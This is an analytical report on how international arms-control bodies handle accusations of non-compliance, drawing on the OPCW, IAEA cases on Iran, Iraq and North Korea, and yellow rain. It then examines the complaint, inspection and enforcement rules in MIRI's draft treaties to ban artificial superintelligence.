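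Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled that the dismissal was unlawful, reasoning that an agency's officials could not be independent if member states could remove its head whenever they liked. It awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of his term and 50,000 euros in moral damages. By then his successor had been in office for a year, and the United States had invaded Iraq. Such a ruling compensates a dismissed official, but it comes too late to protect an investigation.

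Governments can also pressure a director-general by opposing reappointment, which requires no accusation of misconduct. The United States tried to deny ElBaradei a third term in 2005, after he disputed its claims about Iraq. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that American officials had intercepted his telephone calls with Iranian diplomats and were looking for material to use against him. Other governments did not support the campaign, and the United States eventually joined the consensus to reappoint him.

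Grossi has faced pressure mainly from the other side. Iran's mission in Vienna demanded that the agency stop its "politically influenced reporting", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), and ABNA repeats the accusation that he helped prepare the way for the attacks. He also had a personal reason to please governments on both sides of the dispute after Argentina nominated him for UN secretary-general in November 2025, because any permanent member of the Security Council, including Russia, China and the United States, could veto him. There is no clear sign that this changed his reports, but it would be easier to trust a director-general who could not seek another post that depends on the same governments.

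### How governments voted in the Board

Politics is easiest to see in the Board's votes. Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006 and voted against it in 2026, although the second case followed six years of investigation and Iran had far more enriched uranium by then. Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the agency considers enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further.

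The evidence does not explain the change well. Relations between the permanent members had collapsed over the war in Ukraine, in which Russia used Iranian-designed drones. The United States had also withdrawn from the nuclear deal in 2018, while Iran was still keeping to it, and had later bombed Iran's facilities. Russia and China therefore had both a principled objection to the sponsors' conduct and an interest in protecting a partner, and an outsider cannot tell from their votes alone how much each motive mattered.

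India's vote in 2005 shows that the sponsors also used their influence. India had close energy ties with Iran, and its officials opposed a finding against Iran until shortly before the meeting, but India then voted for one. The Militant, a partisan source relying on the Washington Post, attributed the change to intense American lobbying. At the time, India was negotiating an agreement with the United States that would give it access to civilian nuclear technology even though it was outside the NPT. In January 2006, the American ambassador in New Delhi publicly warned that the agreement could fail in Congress if India did not vote against Iran again. In February, India voted to report Iran to the Security Council.

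If the Board had used the two-thirds rule of the OPCW's Executive Council in these cases, a report would have needed 24 votes, and only the one of February 2006 would have passed. The higher threshold would have made it harder for the sponsors to win by lobbying, but it would also have given more power to governments that wanted to avoid taking sides.

The Board's votes also affected later fact-finding. Iran reduced its cooperation after the 2006 report, threatened to do so again before the June 2025 finding, and cancelled the agreement on renewed inspections after the Board's resolution in November 2025. After each vote, the agency had more political support but, at least for a while, less information. The bombing makes it impossible to say how much access the agency would have lost because of the June 2025 finding alone.

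### The Council since September 2026

The day after the Board's vote, the Council met to discuss its Iran sanctions committee. The committee had no chair, and according to Arab News it had not met since its revival a year earlier, because China and Russia deny that the sanctions are in force. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that Nebenzia, Russia's ambassador, said his country would not allow sanctions to return "under any circumstances".

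On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate of the expert panel monitoring the sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted for the draft and two abstained. Britain and its allies consider the sanctions still in force, but the veto left no expert panel to investigate violations. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026) reports that China and Russia had already rejected eight candidates for the panel.

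Grossi briefed the Council on 27 October. Russia and China voted against holding the discussion, but they could not veto the agenda. A News reports that it passed by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Grossi told members that his inspectors had been ready to return for months and that Iran was admitting them only to the Bushehr power plant.

The Council had apparently not adopted a resolution in response to the referral by 19 November, ten weeks after the Board's vote. In 2006 it had issued only a statement by the same stage and did not impose sanctions until December, so the delay alone does not make the second referral a failure. But Russia and China helped draft the measures in 2006, and now they dispute the Council's right to consider the case. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, told AFP that the referral was "an exercise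 in futility", which is probably right in the sense that it will not lead to new sanctions.

On 13 November Grossi sent the Board and the Council another report, urging Iran to take "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. He still could not confirm what had happened to Iran's uranium. Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published the report's text in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), correctly adds that an inability to verify does not prove diversion. At a Board meeting six days later, the four sponsors again accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). With no expert panel, other governments have to rely mainly on the agency for independent information about Iran's nuclear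 programme, but its inspectors have not seen the bombed sites since June 2025.

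## Is an accusing state's intelligence as good as an inspector's evidence?

When a government shuts inspectors out, other states may still learn something from satellites, intercepted calls and informants. The American case against Iraq in 2003 is the best test of such intelligence, because UN inspectors checked parts of the case within weeks and American investigators checked the rest after the invasion.

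On 5 February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, spent about 90 minutes presenting secret intelligence to the Security Council. He assured members that he was giving them "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence" (Powell 2003, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*). Three months earlier, in resolution 1441, the Council had given Iraq a last chance to disarm, and Powell argued that Iraq had wasted it.

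Two teams of inspectors were working in Iraq at the time. Blix, who had left the IAEA in 1997, ran UNMOVIC, the UN commission that covered biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles. The IAEA, under ElBaradei, handled nuclear questions. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, records that inspections stopped on 17 March and that the war began two days later.

After the invasion, the US Defense Secretary and the Director of Central Intelligence set up the Iraq Survey Group to search for the weapons. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to Duelfer's *Finding the Truth*. A presidential commission, the WMD Commission (2005), then examined what had gone wrong and told President George W. Bush in a letter that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. Both bodies were American,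 so neither had an obvious motive to vindicate Iraq or the UN.

| American claim | What inspectors had reported by 7 March 2003 | What American investigators concluded after the war |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for enriching uranium | Probably not; the tubes were for rockets | The tubes were for rockets |
| Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons | No evidence so far | No evidence of any; the main source had made up his story |
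| Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical weapons agent | A few empty munitions, but large quantities unaccounted for | No substantial stockpile |
| Iraq had missiles that exceeded the 150-kilometre limit | Confirmed for one type | Confirmed |
| Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger (not in Powell's speech) | The documents were not authentic | No evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad |

### The aluminium tubes

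A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a fast-turning cylinder called a rotor. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes that could have served as rotors. Powell acknowledged that experts disagreed and that some thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. But he said Iraq wanted them made to much finer tolerances than the United States required for comparable rockets, and that the latest batch had a smooth anodized coating. He asked why Iraq would take such trouble over rockets that would be destroyed when used.

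ElBaradei's inspectors put that question to Iraq, which gave them design documents, purchasing records, committee minutes and samples. ElBaradei's 7 March report to the Council, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, traces the original tolerances to before 1987, when Iraqi engineers measured a few imported rockets in order to copy them. The copies worked badly, and successive committees kept changing the specifications. Centrifuge experts from several countries also told the IAEA that Iraq was very unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to turn the tubes into rotors.

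The Iraq Survey Group heard much the same after the war. Engineers had tightened the specifications to make the rockets more accurate and to look effective to a demanding superior. The coating was probably meant to prevent corrosion, which had caused misfires.

American analysts could have reached this conclusion earlier. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as tubes for rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The US Energy Department, which has most of the government's nuclear expertise, considered the tubes a poor fit for centrifuges. The CIA drew more confidence from the Army's specialists in conventional weapons, who wrongly thought the tubes were a poor choice for rockets.

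Everyone agreed that the tubes could be adapted for centrifuges, but this was weak evidence that Iraq meant to do so, because the tubes could also be used in rockets and matched a known rocket much better. Many analysts still treated it as evidence of Iraq's intent. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. After that, almost nothing Iraq said or produced could have changed the agency's mind.

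The rocket explanation also left some questions open. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had earlier used cheaper tubes, and that shortly before the war it was accepting lower-quality Iraqi-made tubes while still trying to import better ones. The group blamed this largely on bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials. ElBaradei had been right to tell the Council only that a link to centrifuges was unlikely and that his staff would keep investigating.

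### Four sources for the mobile laboratories

Powell described factories on trucks and railway wagons that could produce anthrax and botulinum toxin and move away before inspectors came. He cited four Iraqi sources, the most important of whom was a chemical engineer who claimed to have supervised one of these factories and to have been there when an accident killed 12 technicians in 1998. Powell thought Iraq had perhaps 18 such trucks and asked how inspectors could find them among the thousands of trucks on its roads.

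UNMOVIC had looked for them. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Council on 7 March that his inspectors had visited several sites, including some that Iraq had not declared. They had seen mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activities. Blix did not claim to have disproved the story. He wanted to add random checks on road traffic, but he would have needed more staff to do them.

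The engineer, whom American intelligence called "Curveball", had invented his account. The WMD Commission found that almost all the agencies' information about the mobile factories came from him. The Defense Department officials who collected his reports failed to vet him, and CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because his story fitted what they already believed.

Some officials seriously doubted Curveball before Powell spoke, but nobody told Powell, who was trying to remove questionable claims from his speech. A CIA officer told the commission of warning the agency's director, George Tenet, by telephone against relying on Curveball. According to the officer, Tenet replied "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet and his deputy, John McLaughlin, said they did not recall such warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

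Powell also used information from another source whom American officials had formally discredited almost a year earlier. The Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated that source's report and then failed to make sure others stopped using it.

Four witnesses are much better evidence than one only if they are independent. Suppose any informant has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. If four informants err independently, the chance that all of them are wrong is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. If three of them repeat what the first has said, it is still 30 per cent. Members of the Council had no way to tell whether the witnesses were independent. Even the president could have been misled in this way, since the commission observed that he received frequent short reports on the same topic, which seemed to confirm one another even when they all came from one source.

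### Trucks beside a bunker

For chemical weapons, Powell relied heavily on photographs, although he also played an intercepted radio conversation about "nerve agents". One satellite image showed munitions bunkers at Taji, near Baghdad. Powell called four of them active chemical bunkers because a special security building and a decontamination truck stood nearby. In another image, taken on 22 December 2002, the building and the truck were gone from two of the bunkers, and UN vehicles were arriving. He suspected that somebody had warned Iraq about the visit.

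Blix (2003) replied nine days after the speech, in *Briefing of the Security Council*. Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected inspectors to go there. The two images were taken several weeks apart, so the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity" as an attempt to hide something. His inspectors had also seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance about their visits to any site.

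Powell's photograph was real, but its meaning depended on what the truck was for and why it had left. He also treated the empty bunkers as a sign of concealment, so inspectors could not weaken his case by finding nothing in them.

The inspectors could not rule out chemical weapons either. By mid-February they had collected more than 200 chemical samples, and the results so far agreed with Iraq's declarations. But an Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix warned the Council against concluding either that the material existed or that it did not. According to Arms Control Today, the Iraq Survey Group eventually established that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile in 1991. Iraq had done so without inspectors present and could not produce adequate records twelve years later.

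Powell was right about the missiles, but that evidence was hardly secret. Iraq had declared the al-Samoud 2 itself, and experts from several countries calculated from Iraqi data that it could fly farther than 150 kilometres. Iraq disputed the result but then gave in, and by 7 March it had destroyed 34 of the missiles under UNMOVIC's supervision.

### The papers from Niger

Powell did not mention uranium from Africa, although Bush had raised it in his State of the Union address eight days earlier. The claim came largely from a foreign intelligence service, which had reported that Niger planned to send Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. American agencies had included the claim in their main assessment of Iraq in October 2002, though not among their key judgments.

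UN News' *IAEA chief sees no proof of illegal nuclear activity* reports that ElBaradei told the Council on 14 February that his agency had recently received more information on the subject. Three weeks later he reported that the documents behind the claim were "not authentic". His staff had questioned both governments and compared the papers' form, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence from the government of Niger. Outside experts agreed. Iraq also offered an innocent explanation for the story, that one of its officials had visited Niger and other African countries in February 1999.

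This was ordinary detective work that required no spies, but the agency did need the papers themselves, which several states had supplied. If those states had handed over only a summary, ElBaradei's staff would have had no signatures to compare. The WMD Commission listed the American agencies' own failure to authenticate the documents among the reasons they misjudged Iraq's nuclear programme.

### Yellow rain

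Physical samples can be as hard to judge as documents when they come from an accuser. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, announced physical evidence that mycotoxins, which are poisons from moulds, had been used as weapons in South-East Asia. Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill or killed them. The United States blamed the Soviet Union and its allies in the region.

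Haig's initial evidence was a single leaf and stem from Cambodia, on which an American university laboratory had detected the toxins. Later samples mostly came from refugees and resistance fighters, who gave them to officials some time after the alleged attacks. For most of the yellow rain samples, nobody could reconstruct the *chain of custody*, the record of where a sample came from, who handled it and how it was stored. Laboratory tests for toxins could not supply that information.

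The UN General Assembly had already asked for an investigation in December 1980. A group of experts interviewed refugees in Thailand but could not enter Laos or Cambodia. In late 1982 they reported that they could not say the allegations were proven, but could not disregard circumstantial evidence that someone might have used a toxic chemical in some cases.

Meanwhile, scientists had noticed that the yellow spots were largely pollen. Meselson, who later led the study of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, proposed with the bee specialist Thomas Seeley and others that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. Colonies leave the nest together and defecate in flight, which produces a yellow shower over a wide area. The pollen grains had lost the protein inside them, as happens when bees digest pollen. A British defence laboratory later tested samples and found no mycotoxins.

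The bee explanation accounts well for the spots, but it does not explain every illness or death the refugees described, and it does not rule out every kind of attack. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation. Inspectors could probably have settled the matter if they had reached a village within days, taken samples in front of witnesses and sent sealed portions to several laboratories.

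Accused governments know how to use a gap in the chain of custody, as Russia did in 2026 over the samples from Navalny's body.

### Satellite images in the IAEA's boardroom

In North Korea in 1992 and 1993, inspectors had their own evidence before American intelligence reached the IAEA's Board. According to Findlay's *Proliferation Alert!*, North Korea declared its nuclear material on 4 May 1992, and the first inspectors arrived three weeks later. They had the country's plutonium analysed.

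A laboratory can estimate when plutonium was separated from used reactor fuel. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but one form of plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so measuring both shows roughly how long ago the separation took place. Such measurements showed that North Korea had separated plutonium at least once before the date it admitted in its declaration.

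The agency's staff therefore wanted to see the liquid waste from this work, which would have helped them determine how much plutonium North Korea had made. In December Blix asked for visits to two suspected waste sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. By February 1993 North Korea had refused a special inspection, and Blix took the matter to the Board.

At a closed meeting on 22 February, the Board's members saw American satellite images of a trench leading from North Korea's radiochemical laboratory to an underground waste tank. The United States had never before shared intelligence with the Board. North Korea's ambassador also saw the images and called them fake. Brazil, China, India and Russia had reservations about demanding a special inspection, but in late February the Board unanimously adopted a resolution seeking access to the sites.

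In its resolution, the Board cited "significant inconsistencies" between North Korea's declarations and the inspectors' findings, including the analysis of samples, but did not yet accuse North Korea of non-compliance. North Korea kept refusing access, and on 1 April the Board found it non-compliant and reported it to the Security Council.

The samples showed that the declaration was false, and the images showed where to look next. Even if the ambassador had been right about the images, North Korea would still have had to explain its plutonium. This probably made it easier for governments that distrusted the United States to support the resolution.

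### How the two kinds of evidence compare

Intelligence agencies can watch a site from orbit or recruit an informant without anyone's permission, so they can learn about places that inspectors are not allowed to enter. Inspectors can enter a site, take samples and ask to see purchase orders, but they need the host government to cooperate. Iraq cooperated in 2003 partly under threat of invasion. Blix thought that strong outside pressure might well explain why his teams had much less trouble getting into sites than their predecessors had in the 1990s.

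Inspectors can also show others more of their evidence than an accusing state can. Powell told the Council that he could not reveal everything the United States knew, which was reasonable, since he had informants to protect. Blix said that inspectors must base their reports on evidence they can examine themselves and "present publicly". Diplomats from other countries cannot tell a reliable secret source from an unreliable one like Curveball. Several Council members answered Powell by asking for more time for inspections, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003).

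Publishing the evidence is no guarantee of quality, as Russia's dossier of 2022 showed, but it does let other governments look for the weaknesses.

Accused states get a better hearing from an agency than from a single Council meeting. Sabri and Aldouri (2003), in *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General*, complained that Iraq's delegate got seven minutes to answer Powell. They also argued that resolution 1441 obliged the United States to give its information to the inspectors, who could have checked it before the Council heard it. Powell said his government was giving the inspectors all the relevant information it could.

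The second complaint was more important. If inspectors had examined the Niger papers and the tubes before October 2002, American agencies might have written a different assessment. The inspectors could not have done so, because Iraq had kept them out since 1998. But by February 2003, they could have examined most of what Powell showed.

An accused state's answers need checking as well. In their letter, Sabri and Aldouri quoted Blix as saying that Iraq "always" gave inspectors prompt access, when he had said "almost always". They also claimed that the inspectors had never faced obstacles, although several Iraqi scientists had refused to speak to the inspectors without an official or a tape recorder in the room.

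An agency can spend months going back and forth over such points, as the IAEA did with North Korea. This makes its findings more reliable, but it can give governments an excuse to put off a decision. Findlay notes that the Board is naturally reluctant to report a fellow member and tends to ask for more verification and reports instead.

### Did anyone exaggerate on purpose?

An accusing government usually wants something, which gives it a reason to overstate its case. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed analysts' judgments about Iraq, and analysts universally told it that they had not altered any. But the Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) argued that the public still could not tell whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard.

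The commission's account shows that analysts could go badly wrong without any pressure. They knew that Iraq had used chemical weapons and had lied to inspectors for years, and they reasonably suspected that it was still hiding something. Over time they began to treat this suspicion as fact and, in effect, demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons. Other countries' intelligence services shared the belief, which made it look better supported than it was.

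Inspectors have biases too. An agency that has overlooked one secret programme will not want to overlook another, and staff who depend on a government for access may hesitate to accuse it. In early 2003 Blix and ElBaradei also knew that their words could help to start or prevent a war. Yet their reports were cautious about both accusing Iraq and clearing it. ElBaradei rejected the claims about tubes and uranium, while Blix told the Council that Iraq had still not given the immediate cooperation that resolution 1441 required.

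### What inspectors miss without tips

Before 1991 the IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared sites for years without discovering its secret enrichment programme. Intelligence agencies had not done much better. In November 1990 American analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to one than almost anyone expected. According to the WMD Commission, this surprise still influenced them in 2002, when they worried about underestimating Iraq again.

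Inspectors needed outside help to uncover Iraq's weapons programme. Blix recalled that in 1991 several inspections based on information from one government had helped reveal important parts of it. In 1995 Hussein Kamil, who had run Iraq's weapons industries, defected. The inspectors then received many documents and much equipment, including some that he had earlier ordered his staff to hide.

Tips were useful in 2003 as well. One led inspectors to the home of an Iraqi scientist, where they found about 2,000 pages, mainly on enriching uranium with lasers. Powell presented this as dramatic proof of concealment, but Iraq replied that it had given the IAEA the same information in 1994. Other tips led to sites that held nothing or only conventional munitions. Inspectors still learned from these visits that Iraq moved conventional weapons around the country, so a convoy of trucks was not necessarily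 suspicious. Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

### Before an agency relies on a tip

An agency should therefore accept intelligence from states, but treat it as a reason to look and not as a finding. The cases suggest several things it should do first:

- **Get the original material.** The agency needs the document or the dated image, along with the analyst's conclusion. It should also ask early, since the intelligence on Syria's reactor came too late.
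- **Ask whether the sources are independent.** A government can usually say whether several reports come from the same person without naming that person.
- **Look for an innocent explanation and test it.** For the tubes, this meant comparing them with Iraq's known rockets as well as with centrifuges.
- **Collect its own evidence.** Inspectors should take the samples themselves, document who handles them and let the accused state respond to the results.
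- **Tell the board what depends on intelligence.** If the government later withdraws a report, the agency must be able to find and correct every conclusion based on it.

The hardest case is a state that refuses access, because the agency then cannot check the tip at all. It can still report the refusal to its board without vouching for the intelligence. But if a tip alone justified an intrusive inspection, any government could send inspectors into a rival's military sites by inventing one, and the rival would have a fair reason to turn them away. The agency should therefore normally have some evidence of its own before it insists on access, as it had from plutonium samples in North Korea.

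## Who starts non-compliance proceedings in the AI treaties drafted so far?

As of October 2026, no AI treaty with a procedure for handling violations appears to be in force. The Council of Europe adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024, but *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists it among efforts that many researchers consider insufficient. Many of these efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, which leave little to enforce.

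Rules for accusing a state of violating an AI treaty exist only in unofficial drafts. The two fullest drafts come from authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants governments to halt the most advanced AI development. Both would ban *artificial superintelligence*, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

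The earlier draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* by If Anyone Builds It, accompanied a book published in September 2025. It acknowledges that its drafters are not policymakers or experts in international law. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) revised it into an agreement led by the United States and China, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They conceded that governments lacked the political will to adopt it, and Scher and colleagues (2026) repeated this in a conference version that appeared on 15 July 2026.

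### A complaint with a five-day deadline

Under both drafts, any party can start a case by raising a concern about another party's compliance, even if the situation is only ambiguous. The party raising the concern notifies the accused party and informs the director-general and the Executive Council, the governing body. The accused party must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

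If the answer does not resolve the matter, the complaining party can ask the Council to step in and request a challenge inspection. The Council may ask the technical staff for more documents or hold closed technical sessions. If it finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that other parties use force.

The drafters borrowed this procedure from the CWC but cut the time limit for answering questions from ten days to five. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from If Anyone Builds It, says they did so because digital developments can spread quickly, and that even five days may be too long.

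A rough calculation supports that worry. The November draft prohibits training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that computer chips perform. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² operations. At the same efficiency, 1,600 chips would reach the draft's limit in a week, and 16,000 would reach it in less than a day. A secret training run could therefore finish before the accused government had to explain it.

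Neither draft sets a deadline for the Council to rule on a complaint. The September draft allows 24 hours to seek consensus before a vote, but that passage concerns changes to technical rules, so it may not apply to complaints.

Both drafts make a violation easier to prove by requiring the parties to assume that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence. The complaining state would not have to prove the developer's intent, which was the main difficulty with Iraq's aluminium tubes.

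### A council of fifteen

The September draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency with the same three bodies as the OPCW: a conference of all parties, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on the IAEA, which already existed. An AI treaty would have to create its own agency.

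The Executive Council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each hold a seat, and the parties would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats distributed by region. This is the same composition as the Security Council's, but no member would have a veto. A challenge inspection would need the approval of a majority of the Council, which is eight members if the majority is counted from the full membership. The elected members could therefore approve an inspection in China or the United States even if all five permanent members voted against it.

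The September draft cites the CWC's challenge inspections as its model but reverses the default. An OPCW inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, whereas the AI agency's inspection goes ahead only if a majority votes for it. If five of the 15 members supported an inspection and ten abstained to avoid offending the accused, the inspection would proceed under the CWC's rule but fail under the September draft.

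The drafters also left out the CWC's rule that the accusing and accused states take no part in this decision. An accused state's vote would seldom change the result in a council of 15.

The agency's staff could also start a case. The Council may consider an inspection based on the staff's analysis, even if no government has requested one. The agency can also determine on its own that a declared training run violates the treaty, and it then informs all the parties. This power is the closest either draft comes to the IAEA inspectors' duty to report non-compliance, but it covers only declared training. To inspect a hidden data centre, the staff would still need the Council's approval.

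### A council of two

In the November draft, the Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and it can admit more members later. The draft drops the conference of all parties. Other states can join the Council's discussions only if the Council invites them, and they do not vote.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for this design. The United States and China lead the world in AI, so no agreement would work without them. A small council can also adapt the rules faster, and both countries can keep relying on their own intelligence services instead of handing verification to an international body.

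The Council makes all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and the draft explicitly requires consensus for a challenge inspection. Suppose the United States suspects that China is hiding a data centre, sends it a notice and receives an unconvincing answer five days later. The United States can then request an inspection, but the request fails unless China agrees.

Even if China agreed to the inspection, it could reject individual inspectors, because both the inspected and the requesting party must approve the team. It could later refuse to find a violation or support any penalty. (The draft does not define "proactive", so an American lawyer might argue that a finding of violation does not need consensus, though the inspection clearly does.) The United States could protect itself in the same way if China accused it.

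A veto could thus stop a case before any inspector had seen the site, and long before the case reached the United Nations. At the IAEA, by contrast, Russia and China could not stop the Board from reporting Iran in September 2026. China and the United States would also keep their vetoes in the Security Council, so each could block a case against itself at either stage.

The consensus rule also affects countries outside the Council. If Japan accused China, China would have to answer within five days but could then block any further step. Either Council member could also block action against an ally. Adding members to the Council would not solve this while the rule remained, because each new member would also have a veto.

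MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that the Council "may serve as a neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It could plausibly do so when two other countries disagree and neither the United States nor China has much at stake, but it cannot be neutral in a dispute between the United States and China, its only two members.

| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can raise a concern | Any party | Any party |
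| Time for the accused to explain | Five days | Five days |
| Who approves a challenge inspection | A majority of a 15-member council | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Who approves the inspectors | The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection | The same |
| Who finds a violation | The council, by majority | The council, apparently by consensus |
| Say of other parties | They elect ten council members and vote in the conference | They can join discussions by invitation |
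| Who can appeal to the Security Council | Any party | Any party |

Under the November draft, a declared training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, so either side can stop it by refusing. Inspecting a suspected secret run also requires agreement, so a disagreement keeps inspectors out. A government that expected an objection would therefore have some reason not to declare its project, although it would risk discovery by foreign intelligence services.

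### What can the technical staff do?

The November draft replaces the agency with a Coalition Technical Body. States must give this body registers of their larger groups of AI chips and tell it in advance about training runs above 10²² FLOP. The body also receives tips from governments and whistleblowers.

The technical body can pause a declared training run that shows worrying capabilities. Its director-general can change the training limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. The staff cannot order a challenge inspection, find a state in violation or refer a case to the Security Council, although they can give the Council an analysis that leads it to consider an inspection, as in the September draft. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, presumably including an order to pause training.

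The director-general has one way to raise an alarm. The technical body tests AI models from declared training runs, and the director-general may release detailed information to the parties or the public if this seems necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. Releasing it would put pressure on a government but would not start formal proceedings. It would also be of little use against a secret project whose model the staff had never tested.

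The consensus rule in the November draft may give the director-general some protection, because a recall takes a decision of the whole Council and neither the United States nor China could dismiss the director-general alone. The September draft would require only a two-thirds majority for a recall. However, under the November draft, a director-general who wanted a second four-year term would need the support of both countries, and so would have a reason to avoid offending either.

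States would do most of the searching for hidden violations. The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort based on their intelligence services, interview AI researchers, and place auditors in organizations that might be doing prohibited research. Scher and colleagues argue that building a comparable intelligence service inside the technical body would be unprecedented, and also unnecessary because every state would have a strong reason to look for cheating.

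Many parties would have a strong reason to look for violations but no satellites or spies capable of finding a hidden data centre, just as the Netherlands could not monitor the seabed in 1977. They would depend for information on the two powers, which might not share everything they knew.

The rules on sharing information create another problem. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. If an employee of a Chinese laboratory reported a secret training run, the body would have to pass the report to the Chinese government. The draft also requires the body to protect the employee's identity, but a detailed report can reveal its author even without a name. The body would also have to give China any American intelligence it received about the laboratory.

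Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would therefore have good reason to withhold their best evidence from the technical body. The September draft has no such rule, so its secretariat could examine a tip about a powerful state without having to send that state a copy.

### The Security Council as a step before force

Neither draft's article on disputes mentions the United Nations, and referral appears only in the commentary. Scher and colleagues cite the CWC's referral rule in their commentary and add that their own council's recommendations "may be similarly escalated". The September draft includes the same comment.

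A comment is a weak basis for an agency referral. Unlike the CWC, the AI drafts neither require a referral nor specify who would send it. Under the November draft, the Executive Council would presumably need consensus to refer a case.

The Security Council appears in Article XII, which covers *Protective Actions*, including cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Before using them, a party should normally try other measures, such as trade restrictions or sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. This appeal would be an ordinary state complaint.

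A party could also skip the appeal, because the four measures are only examples and the duty to try something else first does not apply in emergencies or when time is short. Since the drafters expect threats from superintelligence to develop very quickly, a government that wanted to strike could often claim it had no time for diplomacy.

To justify a Protective Action, a party needs "credible evidence" that someone is conducting prohibited activities or is about to. The action must also be necessary and proportionate, but the party judges all this for itself. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, and under the November draft the United States or China could presumably block a ruling against its own strike. **The United States would therefore need China's consent to inspect a suspected Chinese data centre, but not to attack it.**

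Scher and colleagues reply that no treaty can stop a state from acting when it believes its survival is at stake. They argue that a written rule strengthens deterrence and lets the treaty limit attacks. For example, the attacking state must publicly explain its purpose and may not annex territory. They also hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for the Council's ruling before acting, but the Council might never rule in a dispute between the United States and China.

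Both drafts base Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would dispute that training an AI model is one. Article 51 also requires states to report any act of self-defence to the Security Council immediately. A strike on a data centre could so bring the case to the Council sooner than a complaint would, but the Council would then be discussing the strike as well as the treaty violation.

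### Other proposals

An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), relies on the Security Council much more directly. It would oblige every party to report to the Council any individual or group it suspects of developing or using highly dangerous AI, or of trying to. Reporting would be mandatory, unlike complaints under the BWC, and the clause does not require evidence for the suspicion.

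The clause seems aimed at companies, criminals and other private groups. It does not mention governments, and a government with a secret AI project would be unlikely to report itself. A separate article requires parties to report suspected non-compliance with the treaty but does not specify a recipient. States that disagree about the treaty must consult and settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful method of their choice. At least at first, no institution would decide whether a state had broken the rules, because Miotti leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations.

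Miotti also notes that António Guterres, then UN Secretary-General, supported an AI organization similar to the IAEA. If governments copied the IAEA's Statute for such an organization, inspectors would have to report violations and a board could refer a state to the Security Council by simple majority. If they copied only the IAEA's inspections, they would still have to decide who could start a case.

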